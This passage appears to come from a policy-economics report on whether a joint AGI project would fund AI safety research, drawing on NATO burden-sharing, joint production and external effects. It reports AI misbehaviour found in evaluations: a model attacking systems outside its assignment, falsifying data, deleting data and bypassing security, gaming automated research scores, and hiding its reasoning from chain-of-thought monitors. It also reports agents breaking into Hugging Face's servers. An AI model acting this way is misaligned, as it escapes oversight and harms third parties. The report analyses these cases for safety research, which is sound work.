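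This result also fits poorly with the joint-product account. If private benefits and flexible response had made most allies eager to match American increases, free riding should have been less common. The two sets of findings may still be compatible, since an ally can respond weakly to the United States and strongly to its European neighbours. The curves could also have kept sloping down after 1973, even though their slopes became less negative.

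The American burden also changed. Harrison reproduces estimates from a 1999 book by Sandler and Hartley of each member's share of the benefits, based on its population, GDP and exposed borders. In 1975 the United States received 32% of the benefits and paid 60% of the costs. By 1985, after rearming under Carter and Reagan, it received 34% and paid 72%. Harrison takes this as a return to the pattern of the 1960s, when one ally supplied most of a shared good.

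PoliSciData summarises a study that found no match between allies' burdens and benefits after 2002. Their spending responded more to exposed borders and the risk of terrorism than to the size of the economy or population they had to protect. This fits the idea that private security needs drive budgets, though it provides little evidence about whether one ally's spending encourages another's.

Before 1945, free riding seems to have been unusual. Harrison cites work by Wallace Thies on seven pairs of allies, in five of which defending territory mattered more than deterrence. In those five, each partner's forces were a poor substitute for the other's, and smaller, poorer countries tended to carry the heavier burden. In the Triple Entente and the Triple Alliance before the First World War, most great powers treated most of their formal allies as rivals. German troops, for instance, could do little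 for Austria in the Balkans.

E-International Relations' *What Do We Know about Alliances and Military Spending?* reports little consensus among economists and political scientists on whether alliances raise or lower their members' spending. The NATO studies make a fairly strong case that private benefits matter and a weaker one that complementarity can reverse free riding.

### How much an AGI project would resemble an alliance

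Like NATO, an AGI project would have a few members of very unequal size, each with national reasons to pay, and no authority above them that could tax them. But most of the evidence comes from countries that own their armies and set their own budgets every year, whereas an AGI project might have one budget and one set of laboratories.

NATO's shared infrastructure, such as pipelines and supply depots, is probably a closer comparison. Members negotiated what percentage of the cost each would pay. Olson and Zeckhauser's figures for 1960 imply that the United States had 63% of the members' combined income and did 74% of their military spending, but paid only 37% of the infrastructure bill. Smaller economies tended to spend a larger share of their income on infrastructure (the correlation between national income and that share was −0.54), the reverse of the pattern for military spending.

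Olson and Zeckhauser give two explanations. Under a percentage agreement, a country that agrees to another pipeline pays only part of the cost, so it has less reason to hold back. The facilities were also in continental Europe, where they brought in foreign currency and eventually became the host country's property. Both explanations could apply to an AGI project that fixed its members' shares in advance and put laboratories or data centres in the smaller states. The reaction curve would matter less in such a project because a member could not quietly cut its own contribution while the others carried on, but it would matter again whenever the members renegotiated the total.

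Other differences could make free riding worse. Allies must pay for deterrence every year, whereas a safety method stays available once someone has published it, so a state could join late and use everything earlier members had discovered. The source of the danger differs too. NATO's forces were meant to deter an outside enemy, while an AGI project's safety research would partly protect its members from the systems they were building. That gives members a direct interest in safety, but a larger project might also increase the danger its safety research was meant to reduce.

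Members of an AGI project might be able to create complementarity by agreement, as NATO did when it adopted flexible response, a new war plan that tied its nuclear and conventional forces together. They could agree that nobody may deploy a new system until it passes tests based on the project's safety research. Each advance in safety would then open up new uses for capability that the members already owned. But if the safety research fell behind, members would be paying for systems they were not allowed to use, and a state that cared mostly about capability might prefer to get it elsewhere.

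## Whether building frontier AI produces safety knowledge

A state can want both safety and capability and still get only capability, because the result depends on what the project's researchers work on. The basic model assumes that each unit of contribution produces a fixed γ units of safety, but the size of γ for an AGI project is an empirical question.

### Cheaper together, but not automatic

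Two outputs are complements in production when work on one makes the other cheaper. One test compares costs. Let C(K, S) be the cost of producing K units of capability and S units of safety in a single project. Joint work saves money if

C(K, S) < C(K, 0) + C(0, S).

One project that both builds capability and does safety research may cost less than two separate projects that each do only one. Economists call this saving economies of scope.

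Suppose training a frontier model costs 100 and studying how to control it costs another 20 (the figures are invented). One project can do both for 120. Two separate projects would cost 220 if the safety researchers had to train their own model, so joint work would save 100. But if they could rent access to the other project's model for 5, separate projects would cost 125 and joint work would save only 5.

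Economies of scope make safety research cheaper to add, but somebody still has to decide to do it. A state that wants only capability can pay 100 for the model, skip the 20 for safety research, and still get the model it wants.

Building capability necessarily produces safety knowledge only if the two come in fixed proportions, as beef and hide do from a steer. If the proportions can vary, managers choose how to divide chips and staff, and computing time used for capability is unavailable for safety. A real project would probably fall in between, where some safety knowledge would come from capability work and the rest would need its own staff.

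The size of that by-product determines whether dedicated safety work is needed. Suppose a unit of capability work yields 2 units of capability and 0.2 of safety, while a unit of dedicated safety work yields 2 units of safety and no capability (again, invented figures). A state that values each further unit of capability at 4 and of safety at 2 gets 8.4 from the capability work and 4 from the safety work, so it pays only for capability work. Ten such states together would get 12 from the capability work and 40 from the safety work, because all ten benefit from the safety but only one gets the capability. If the by-product were 2 instead of 0.2, nobody would need dedicated safety work, because capability work would supply just as much safety as well as the capability.

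### The case for working close to the frontier

There are good reasons to expect economies of scope. Safety researchers need access to new models because weaker ones may not have the same failures, and they use the same chips and many of the same engineering skills as capability researchers. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* warns that the separate safety project it describes could draw researchers away from the companies developing frontier systems. The researchers might then understand those systems less well, and the companies would lose in-house expertise. Giving company researchers joint appointments or advisory roles at the project could reduce the problem.

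A separate project would also need the companies' permission to study their models. Companies might refuse, since someone with enough access could copy a model or work out how to build one. An AGI project that trained its own models would not need this permission. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* also expects an international body set up to provide frontier AI would probably do safety research anyway, and could easily use more funding for it.

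But a lot of safety work doesn't need full access to the newest system. Researchers can develop tests of a model's behavior, or attack it to find weaknesses, through the kind of remote connection that paying customers use. Mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what the calculations inside a model do, requires the model's weights (the numbers learned in training), but an older model may be good enough. For this work, the cost of access is closer to the 5 in the example than to the 100.

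Outside tests of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, show both the uses and the shortcomings of limited access. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes results from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which did not build the model but built a simulated cybersecurity exercise to see whether it would attack targets outside its assignment. The model did so in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out.

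Apollo Research, a firm that tests models for deception, tested a near-final version of Astra for three days and could read its reasoning on two of them. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra often remarked in its reasoning that it was probably being tested. For this reason, and because the testing period was short, Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehavior were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment. It also couldn't compare how often the two models noticed the testing, because it had no access to Sol's reasoning. Outsiders can do important safety work, but the developer controls their access to the models and their reasoning.

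Doing safety and capability work in the same building also has a drawback, because the two compete for the same equipment. While tightening security around Astra, OpenAI paused many computing jobs until it could move them to better-protected systems, and it moved safety and alignment jobs first. That decision helped safety researchers, but managers under more commercial pressure could have put them last.

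### Do stronger models come out safer?

If safety came in fixed proportions with capability, stronger models should score better on safety tests even if no one worked specifically on safety. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) looked for this pattern in *Safetywashing*. They combined scores on 12 standard tests of knowledge and reasoning into one capability score, which captured about 71% of the variation in those scores among the chat models. They then measured how closely the models' capability ranking matched their ranking on each safety test, with higher scores always meaning safer models.

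| What the test rewards | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Recognizing everyday moral considerations | 82% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| Giving chat answers that people would prefer | 79% |
| Avoiding stereotypes in ambiguous questions | −37% |
| Resisting jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's refusals) | −28% to −43% |
| Not repeating the user's opinion back | −67% |
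| Lacking knowledge useful for weapons or cyberattacks | −81% to −88% |

For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. About half of the safety tests were so closely tied to capability that a company could raise its score just by training a bigger model and then advertise the result as safety progress, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing. On the other tests, stronger models were no safer or were clearly worse. (The last row is true almost by definition, since a model that knows more chemistry also knows more dangerous chemistry.)

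These correlations don't directly measure γ. Companies that train large models may also spend more on safety training, so a positive correlation could partly reflect dedicated safety work. The tests also measure how a model behaves, whereas an AGI project's safety output is knowledge that other people can use. If a larger model repeats fewer misconceptions, its owner has a better product, but nobody has necessarily learned a method for making models truthful.

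Later studies have found an even weaker connection between ability and safety. *PropensityBench* (2025) compared models' tendency to behave dangerously, in areas such as cybersecurity and self-proliferation, with their ratings on LMArena, a widely used measure of general language ability. The correlation between ability and safety was about 0.10.

Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, ran four safety tests for AI agents on up to 22 models and found that the apparent link between safety and capability can depend on how one test is scored. In that test, R-Judge, a model must read records of an agent's actions and identify the unsafe ones. Scores that averaged accuracy on safe and unsafe records had a correlation of 0.71 with general knowledge. Accuracy on the safe records alone had a correlation of 0.16, down from 0.85 when the sample had only nine models. In a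 separate set of fictional scenarios that tempted models to blackmail someone or leak information, models with more general knowledge tended to behave worse (a correlation of −0.44). Wang and colleagues call their analysis exploratory, and the drop from 0.85 to 0.16 is a good reason to distrust any such figure from a handful of models.

It makes little sense to ask for a single γ, because "safety" covers different properties. Capability work may improve one kind of safety a lot, leave another unchanged and make a third worse. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 tests, 39 of them for safety. Tests meant to measure the same safety property often ranked the models quite differently. One popular measure of bias agreed more with tests of reasoning than with other tests of bias, and it is often the only bias result in recent commercial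 releases. Ren and colleagues had criticized a similar measure two years earlier.

*Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of how AI agents fail, also finds that capability and safety improve only partly together. Training aimed specifically at safety made agents considerably less vulnerable than greater capability alone would predict. In the model's terms, this additional safety came from dedicated work and was not a by-product of capability work.

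### Capability as a research tool

Capability might help safety less directly, by making safety research cheaper. The best evidence comes from *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), in which agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 did the research themselves. (Anthropic employs or funds two of the three authors.) The agents tried to fix ten known failures, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with jailbreaks, in small open models with roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters.

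For each failure, four agents surveyed the literature, and then five others worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would propose a training method, write a short paper on it before seeing any results, and submit its code to an automated monitor. If the monitor approved the code, the agent trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and a separate program scored the model. The agents could see and build on one another's results, but they never saw the test questions. The monitor prohibited them from copying the behavior of a stronger model.

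On all ten failures, the highest-scoring method also beat the untrained model on a test the agents had not been told about. Selected methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. But the improvements were far from complete. In experiments on sycophancy, the full system closed between 23% and 29% of the gap between the original score and a perfect one.

Chen and colleagues also paid 28 people with experience in AI safety to propose methods for seven of the failures, with up to eight hours for each idea. The best automated method beat the best human one on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favored the agents, because the people couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. The difference in cost, about $4 an hour to run an agent and $150 for a researcher, is harder to dismiss.

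This is fairly strong evidence that greater capability can lower the cost of some safety research, but weaker evidence for combining capability and safety work in one project. Once a company sells access to a capable model, an independent group can rent it for a few dollars an hour and run such experiments on open models without training a frontier model itself. Someone also has to choose to use the agents for safety research, since the same agents could instead look for ways to make models more capable.

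Another experiment in the study did have to be run inside a frontier company, because it used an unfinished model that outsiders couldn't access. Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5, a slightly less capable model, try to improve an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the early version scored 65% on a simulated audit of all ten failures, while the released model scored 72%. The winning method used only about 2,400 training examples. The agents had been optimizing for this audit, so the score may overstate how well they did.

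All of this research aimed to improve a score. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), by Bowkis and colleagues, argues that important parts of alignment research have no such score and are hard for people to check. Automated researchers could then produce convincing work with systematic errors that neither people nor other agents notice, even if no agent intends to deceive. A project might become wrongly confident that its next system is safe.

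Chen and colleagues accept that their results may not extend to work of this sort. They caught agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same model in the hope of a luckier score, and they note that their agents weren't trying very hard to avoid detection. They also expect that safety may improve more slowly than capability, because some failures will appear only during days-long tasks, and researchers will need many long runs to study them. If so, cheaper research labor would help both kinds of work but would lower the ratio of safety to capability that a given budget produces.

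### When a stronger model is harder to watch

Astra is a more troubling case. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes the model as better aligned than Sol but harder to monitor. Models of this type write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and a second AI system can read it for signs of misbehavior. Monitorability is how well the second system can catch that misbehavior.

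OpenAI compared the two models by replaying 54,218 internal coding tasks with simulated tools, so that nothing real could break. Its monitor flagged 34 of Astra's responses for serious misbehavior, such as deleting data without permission or bypassing security controls, compared with 73 of Sol's. Astra more often showed signs of recognizing that it was in a test (9.6% of tasks against 2.8%), which could have made it behave better than usual. But the gap in flagged responses remained when OpenAI excluded tasks in which either model had said it might be in a test.

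Astra's system card reports a "substantial decrease" in how well monitors could detect misbehavior from the model's reasoning. The model was less likely to write down incriminating information and had more control over what its reasoning contained. It could also do much more without writing any reasoning, which leaves a monitor with only its actions to judge. The most worrying results came from tests in which OpenAI told the model to avoid detection, so they measure what it can do rather than its usual behavior.

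Astra's control over its reasoning grew during reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. This control was correlated with the ability to work without written reasoning, but OpenAI has not established the cause. A causal link would count against joint production, since doing more in fewer written steps is a form of capability.

Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses looped transformers, which pass information through the same layers of a network repeatedly. OpenAI is quite confident that this design did not cause the increase in control. Outside experts told Fortune they were mainly worried that competitors would copy the technique and take it further, until people could no longer follow a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a forecasting group, urged OpenAI to lead work on an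 industry standard for monitorability.

The results suggest that γ in the joint-product model can be negative for some kinds of safety. Researchers had developed a useful way of supervising AI, and building a stronger model made that method less reliable. The evidence comes from one pair of models from one company, which also ran most of the tests. Still, it directly compares successive frontier systems, so it is better evidence about current development than correlations across older models.

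Astra's better behavior doesn't support the idea of fixed proportions either, because it took deliberate work by OpenAI. The company changed its training data and how it graded the model during training, and used an automated attacker to generate malicious instructions that Astra was trained to resist. Astra resisted 99.79% of one set of attacks hidden in outside material such as web pages, up from 96.23% for the earlier model. This gain came from training aimed at a particular weakness, and a developer that skipped that training might not have achieved it.

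On the other hand, people know about the fall in monitorability only because OpenAI had a frontier model and tested it. Researchers could not have gained this safety knowledge from older systems, because capability work at the frontier created the problem.

### What safety measures cost in performance

If making a model safer also made it much less useful, a state that wanted capability would have a reason beyond the price of the research to avoid safety work. To guard against such losses, Chen and colleagues tested each trained model on general knowledge, mathematics and following instructions, and rejected any method that produced a statistically clear drop on one of the tests. The agents found effective methods for all ten failures within this limit, so large losses of capability are not inevitable. But the tests covered only three abilities and could have missed a small loss.

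The limit ruled out several human ideas that would have improved safety but failed the capability check. On three of the seven failures that people worked on, no human idea passed the check with a score above zero. Researchers seem to have to search for ways to improve safety without a large loss of performance, and cheap automated labor makes that search easier.

Astra offers a similar mixture. OpenAI reports that the model handles harmful requests more safely than its predecessor while refusing fewer harmless ones, so users gave up nothing on that measure. But OpenAI also now checks Astra for misbehavior whenever customers use it with tools, at what it calls "significant compute cost", though it gives no figure. A training method is paid for once per model, while the cost of monitoring grows with use. A state that had bought its share of the project for the capability would therefore keep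 paying for monitoring as long as the system was in use.

### Which safety work needs its own money

The evidence allows a rough sorting. The categories below apply the joint-product model to these findings, and none of the papers uses them.

| Kind of work | Does capability work supply it? | Does it need the newest models? |
|---|---|---|
| Making models more accurate and better at following instructions | Largely | Yes, but developers do it anyway |
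| Fixing known failures that have good tests | Partly, by making the research cheaper | Not to find a method, but to confirm that it still works |
| Designing tests and attacking models to find weaknesses | No | Often, though remote access may be enough |
| Studying the inside of models | No | Perhaps not; older models may do |
| Finding new failures and checking that supervision still works | No, and capability work adds to the need | Yes |
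| Alignment research that people struggle to check | No | Uncertain |

Only the first row resembles the steer and its hide. It also helps the rest of the world least, because the benefit mostly stays inside the product. A state that paid only for capability would get a more accurate assistant, but other countries would learn little about controlling a dangerous one.

Whether safety research needs the newest models is a separate question from whether it needs its own funding. Finding new failures needs both, and an AGI project would have its biggest advantage over a stand-alone safety institute in this work. Studying older models needs funding but could be done almost anywhere, so a state that wanted only this research would have no reason to pay for a frontier project. Part of an AGI project's safety budget would therefore pay for research that universities could do at least as cheaply.

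*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) draws on interviews with experts to describe how the United States government might run its own AGI project. It recommends giving each line of safety research a separate team, writing a plan for using automated researchers on safety as well as capability, and setting up another group to develop ways of verifying international agreements. These are recommendations, not evidence, but they would be unnecessary if building AGI supplied the safety research by itself. An international project would also need to reserve part of its budget for safety research, and its members would have to agree on who controlled that part.

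The sorting can change over time. Ren and colleagues suggest judging a new safety technique partly by whether it makes safety improve with scale from then on. If researchers found a training method that made models harder to jailbreak as they grew, and all developers adopted it, resistance to jailbreaks would become a by-product and the money spent researching it could go elsewhere. Dedicated research can therefore raise γ for later projects.

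Astra shows that γ can also fall. A safety method may stop working on the next generation of models, and this may be starting to happen with reading a model's reasoning. If an AGI project paid for safety research only at the beginning, its methods could, a few years later, suit only systems it no longer used. It would need to pay for more research with each new generation, and to do some of that work before releasing the model, when the project's members would be most impatient to start using it.

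## What non-members receive: safety knowledge and added risk

A country outside the project has no share in its AI systems, but the project's published research may help the country make its own AI safer. The country may also suffer if the project's systems cause damage beyond the laboratory, or if rival powers rush to keep up. The basic model counts only the benefit and assumes that all of the safety knowledge reaches every country.

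### How much safety knowledge gets through

A finding helps a non-member country only if the project publishes it, it works on the systems that country uses, and developers there adopt it. The shares that remain after each stage multiply. In an invented example, suppose a unit of the project's work produces safety knowledge that would be worth 1 to a country able to use all of it. If the project publishes 80% of that value, half of what it publishes suits the country's systems, and local developers adopt half of what suits them, the country receives 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.2. Persuading local developers to adopt the other half would double the benefit without any new research.

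Non-members need skilled people to apply a published method, and Blomquist and colleagues point out that a few institutions and regions have most of the necessary expertise. They add that developing countries may see safety requirements as an obstacle to building their own AI industries. A company in a hurry might also ignore a free method that takes months to install and test.

A single developer that doesn't adopt a published safety method can substantially raise the remaining risk. Suppose ten developers each have a 10% chance of causing a serious accident in a given year, and the method cuts that chance to 1%. If all ten adopt it, the chance of at least one accident falls from 65% to just under 10%. If one refuses, the chance is about 18%.

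The economist Scott Barrett distinguishes public goods that one country can provide for everyone, such as defence against asteroids, from those that depend on whichever country does least, such as eradicating a disease. The research group AI Impacts (2016) puts the technical problems of AI safety in the first group. Blomquist and colleagues see both kinds in AI safety. A breakthrough in proving mathematically that a system meets its specification might need to happen only once, but unsafe development anywhere could endanger everyone. An AGI project is well suited to making discoveries but has much less influence over whether the countries it has excluded will use them.

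### The publish-and-license rule

Under the rule from *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, the project would publish its safety findings, and its members would own its commercial innovations or license them cheaply. The precedent is how CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, handles intellectual property. The rule makes safety findings a public good and commercial innovations a club good.

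This works well for findings that the project can easily classify. Blomquist and colleagues list several kinds of safety work that are separate from capability, including tools for detecting harmful content, incident response plans, and shutdown mechanisms.

The United States also set a precedent during the Cold War, when it shared basic designs for Permissive Action Links with the Soviet Union in the early 1960s (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025, *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*). These devices prevent anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorisation. Both countries wanted to avoid an accidental war, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without giving away weapons secrets.

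#### Findings that also improve capability

Many AI safety findings are harder to separate from advances in capability. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a safety technique that also improves performance. People rate a model's answers, and training steers the model towards the answers they prefer. Blomquist and colleagues call this overlap the "safety-capability paradox" and expect it in alignment and reliability research. They class basic safety tests as separable, but not tests that need sophisticated AI reasoning. The project's members would have a reason to classify borderline findings as commercial and withhold them.

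Publishing everything isn't always best for outsiders either. In the ten-state example, each state values capability at 10 per unit and contributes 11 units, or 110 in total. Suppose 30% of the resulting safety findings also improve capability. If members withhold those findings, outsiders receive 77 units of safety. If members publish them all, outsiders also gain some capability, and membership becomes less valuable. If the value of capability to a contributor fell from 10 to 8, each state would contribute 9 units and outsiders would receive 90. If it fell to 6, each would contribute 7 and outsiders would receive 70, less than the 77 they receive when members withhold some findings.

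Bucknall and colleagues consider which research is safe for rivals to do together. They look for four dangers: the work might advance AI capabilities in general, help the rival catch up, expose other national secrets, or give the rival a chance to do harm, such as by hiding a backdoor in shared software. They judge two areas less risky than the rest: verification, meaning ways to check claims about an AI system or the computing power used to train it, and protocols, such as common standards for reporting accidents. Shared infrastructure is riskier because people can use the same chips and software to build more capable systems. Joint testing is riskier because testers learn how to get the best performance out of a model. For example, telling a model to "think step by step" improved its results on many tasks, and some developers now build that instruction into their products.

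Protocols are easy to share partly because they contain what all the parties already know, so an outsider may learn little from them. Unlike cooperation, publication gives rival engineers no access to the project's computers, but it reaches every rival at once and nobody can take it back.

#### Findings that reveal weaknesses

A paper showing how to get dangerous instructions out of a model helps the model's owner repair it, but anyone else who reads the paper can try the same method. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do scientific research, cites a 2020 argument by Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe that how much publication helps attackers relative to defenders varies by field. They warned against simply copying the rules for disclosing software flaws. A software company can often repair a flaw before the details are published, but nobody can easily repair an open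 model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

One compromise is to publish findings but withhold practical details that could help someone misuse them. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that language models can help people with little training in biology perform at or above expert level. It gives aggregated results and omits all such details. It justifies publication on the grounds that concealment would obscure a fast-changing risk and hinder controls on access.

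*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes a more general four-level disclosure system that separates the evidence for a safety claim from information about capability. At one level, vetted outsiders receive sensitive material so they can repeat the work or look for faults in it. Blomquist and colleagues similarly suggest passing safety advances through trusted intermediaries.

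These arrangements suit a government that needs to know a danger exists, but they are less useful to a developer who has to fix it and may need the missing details. The arrangements also require outsiders to take more on trust. *Autonomous Research Agents* cites work by Charnock and colleagues arguing that restricted access makes outside evaluators more likely to miss problems. Non-members would have better reason to trust an intermediary that included some of their own experts.

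### An accident at another company

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and data for AI developers. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and took full control of one. They obtained some private data and credentials for the company's messaging platform, and put private evaluation data into a public dataset. They also compromised some of OpenAI's research systems, although OpenAI reports that its customers' data was unaffected. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16, four days before OpenAI linked the intrusion to its agents.

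Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents also got into systems outside those two companies, and that OpenAI had failed to act on several earlier warning signs. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, found in its review that about 700 agents attacked Hugging Face directly over six days, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

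METR's independent review was narrow. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that two of its staff and one researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent a total of six days at OpenAI. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) adds that OpenAI asked them to examine only the events of July 7 to 13. The public depends mainly on OpenAI's own account for what happened before and after that week.

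The agents were taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation, which OpenAI runs partly to decide what safeguards a model needs. Safety work can therefore cause harm as well as benefit. An AGI project that spent more on safety might run more dangerous tests and would need to spend some of the money on containing them.

The incident also produced safety knowledge. OpenAI and METR published reports that other developers can use to check their own systems, and OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" because it expected other companies' models to reach similar capabilities soon. Hugging Face suffered part of the harm that produced this knowledge, which is now available to everyone. But one incident is weak evidence of how much harm to expect from each unit of work on AGI, especially since a more capable system could cause much more harm.

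An AGI project could harm outsiders even without an accident. AI Impacts argued in 2016 that other countries would see any state developing superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) as a serious threat. Their fear of falling behind could start a race in which developers put speed ahead of safety. The argument assumes that governments lead AI development, which was not true at the time but would be true of an AGI project. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* warns that a project that gives many countries access to powerful systems may also spread dangerous technology along with the benefits.

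### When states build too much

The net external effect of a unit of work is the safety benefit each state gets from it minus the harm it does to that state. In the example above, the harm is 0.7 and only 0.2 of the safety knowledge reaches each state, so the net external effect is −0.5.

The same figure can be applied to the ten states, with capability still worth 10 per unit and a cost of q²/2. For simplicity, this assumes that every state experiences the same external effect, though members would probably learn more from the safety research than outsiders. A state deciding alone gains 10 − 0.5 = 9.5 from another unit, so it contributes 9.5. The ten states together gain only 10 − 10 × 0.5 = 5, so the best contribution for the group is 5 each. The states therefore contribute too much, whereas in the original example they contributed too little.

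| Net external effect per unit on each state | Each state alone | Joint best for each | Payoff per state when deciding alone | Payoff per state at the joint best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 11 | 20 | 159.5 | 200 |
| +0.3 | 10.3 | 13 | 80.9 | 84.5 |
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 50 | 50 |
| −0.5 | 9.5 | 5 | 2.4 | 12.5 |
| −1 | 9 | 0 | −40.5 | 0 |

States contribute too much here because they want capability. If capability were worth nothing and the external effect were −0.5, no state would contribute, which would also be best for the group. In the bottom row of the table, each state contributes 9 units because it gains from its own contribution, but all ten end up worse off than if the project had never existed.

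The right policy depends on the sign of the external effect. In the original example, a subsidy of 9 per unit led each state to contribute the best amount. With an external effect of −0.5, achieving the same result would require a charge of 4.5 per unit. The provision ratio also becomes misleading, because it was supposed to run from 0 to 1, but here it is 1.9, and a higher number means a worse result.

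Even an agreement among the members to do less would not protect non-members. The example can be extended to include ten non-members, each of which loses 0.5 from every unit and gets no capability. If the members agree on 5 units each, the project totals 50 units, and the members gain 125 in total while the non-members lose 250. The project size that gives all twenty states the highest combined payoff is zero.

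### Opponents who push back

Economists could call such a project an impure public bad, because, like burning coal, it gives a private benefit to whoever pays for it but harms everyone. But a real project might be good for some outsiders and bad for others. A small country with no AI industry might welcome the safety research, while a rival power might care mostly about the military threat.

*On the Private Provision of Contentious Public Characteristics* (Cornes and Rübbelke, 2012) models public effects that some people like and others dislike. Many Swedes are glad to have wolves, for example, but reindeer herders in the north are not, because wolves eat reindeer. In the model, people on each side can spend money to raise or lower the total amount of the effect. Cornes and Rübbelke find that this amount can end up above or below the best level, so there is no general reason to expect too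 little of it.

They also find a kind of waste that does not occur when everyone wants more of a public good. If one person pays to increase the total while another pays to reduce it, both could spend less without changing the total. Extra wealth can be wasted in the same way. If someone on each side receives the same additional income, and a unit of change costs both of them the same amount, they spend all of the extra money opposing each other, which leaves the total and their other spending unchanged.

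The project's lead over a rival power could be a contested effect of this sort. If the members spend another 10 to increase the lead and the rival spends another 10 to close it, the lead may not change. The AGI case could be worse than the model because both efforts add to the risk of accidents, and some of that risk falls on countries that belong to neither side.

In Cornes and Rübbelke's model, people push the total up or down only because they care about the total, whereas members of an AGI project also want capability for its own sake. Cornes and Rübbelke noted that carbon emissions are usually a by-product of making private goods, but left that version of the model for later work. Their results show that providing too much is possible in theory, but not how likely it is for AGI.

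### What would happen without the project

However, the figure of −0.5 compares the project with no AGI work at all. If the states did not build AGI together, companies and individual governments might build it separately. A joint project that replaced several competing ones could reduce the total risk even if its own work were dangerous.

Suppose each unit of the rivals' work has a net external effect of −1, because they hurry more and publish less (another invented number). If each unit of the project's work displaces d units of theirs, its net external effect is

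−0.5 + d.

The project helps outsiders if it displaces more than half a unit of rival work for each unit of its own. With d = 0.8, the effect on outsiders is +0.3, and the states again contribute too little (second row of the table). With d = 0, the project adds its own risk to everyone else's. If it frightened other countries into building more, d would be negative and the outcome would be even worse.

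*International Institutions for Advanced AI* suggests that a neutral coalition with advanced AI could make a race between states less dangerous, because falling behind would matter less and no single power would hold as much of the technology. The coalition might also use its systems to protect outsiders directly, for example by repairing security flaws in critical infrastructure. The paper calls these ideas speculative and warns that systems capable of this protection could also be exceptionally easy to misuse.

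The argument also depends on rivals accepting that the coalition is neutral. Forethought mainly considers a project run by democracies including the United States. Such a project might reduce competition among its members, but it would probably not look neutral to China.

Gans makes a more pessimistic argument about companies in *Can Socially Minded Governance Control the AGI Beast?*, which models an organisation whose funders are willing to give up profit for safety. Even though the model assumes that safe AGI products are possible, the organisation fails to minimise the harm from unrestricted products sold by profit-seeking firms. It can't reach AGI early enough to pre-empt those firms, and once their products are on sale, it has neither the ability nor the incentive to keep people from using them. This would correspond to a low value of d.

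Unlike this organisation, an AGI project would have governments as members, and they could merge the leading companies into the project or prohibit them from building AGI on their own. Gans's result is therefore more worrying for a project that leaves private firms free to compete. A new laboratory set up alongside the existing ones could displace very little of their work at first, while adding a new source of accidents. Merging the existing laboratories would remove rivals from the start. Non-members would then have more reason to support the project, as long as countries outside it did not respond by starting their own.

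## What happens when capability can be bought without the safety research

Private companies could take an AGI project's customers as well as race against it. They could charge less because they would not have to pay for safety research that benefits other countries. Buying capability from such a supplier is called unbundling. If enough states did this, the project would lose the money it had counted on for safety research, even if all of them wanted that research done.

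### Public goods paid for by private sales

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), Mancur Olson asked how large groups manage to lobby governments despite the temptation to free ride. Econlib summarises his answer: an organisation can sell its members something else and spend any above-normal profits on lobbying. Olson called this the by-product theory. Pecorino (2015), reviewing the research that followed the book, describes the same mechanism for a firm that sells a private good and uses the profits to provide a public one.

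Above-normal profits attract competitors. Suppose a farmers' association charges 100 for insurance that costs 90 to provide, and spends the other 10 on lobbying (the figures are invented). An insurer with the same costs could charge 92 and still make money. A farmer who switched would save 8 and lose almost nothing, because losing one customer would barely affect the association's lobbying, which benefits all farmers. But if all the farmers switched, the lobbying would stop.

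An organisation can avoid this if it sells something that members can't easily get elsewhere, such as specialised information about their trade. Some labour unions have instead relied on laws that compelled workers to join. An AGI project would need a similar advantage. Most of its safety research would require a separate budget, so the project would be more like the association that has to fund its lobbying than the farmer who gets a hide with every steer.

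### When a state will buy the bundle

Suppose capability alone costs 100, safety research alone costs 20, and a project that supplies both charges 115, which is its cost. (These numbers are also invented.) A state has already decided that the capability is worth buying, and it values the safety research at 8. It will pay at most 108 for both, so it buys capability alone.

In general, the bundle sells only if it costs no more than capability alone plus what this buyer would pay for the safety output. In the example, the bundle would sell if its cost fell to 108, or if the outside price of capability rose to 107.

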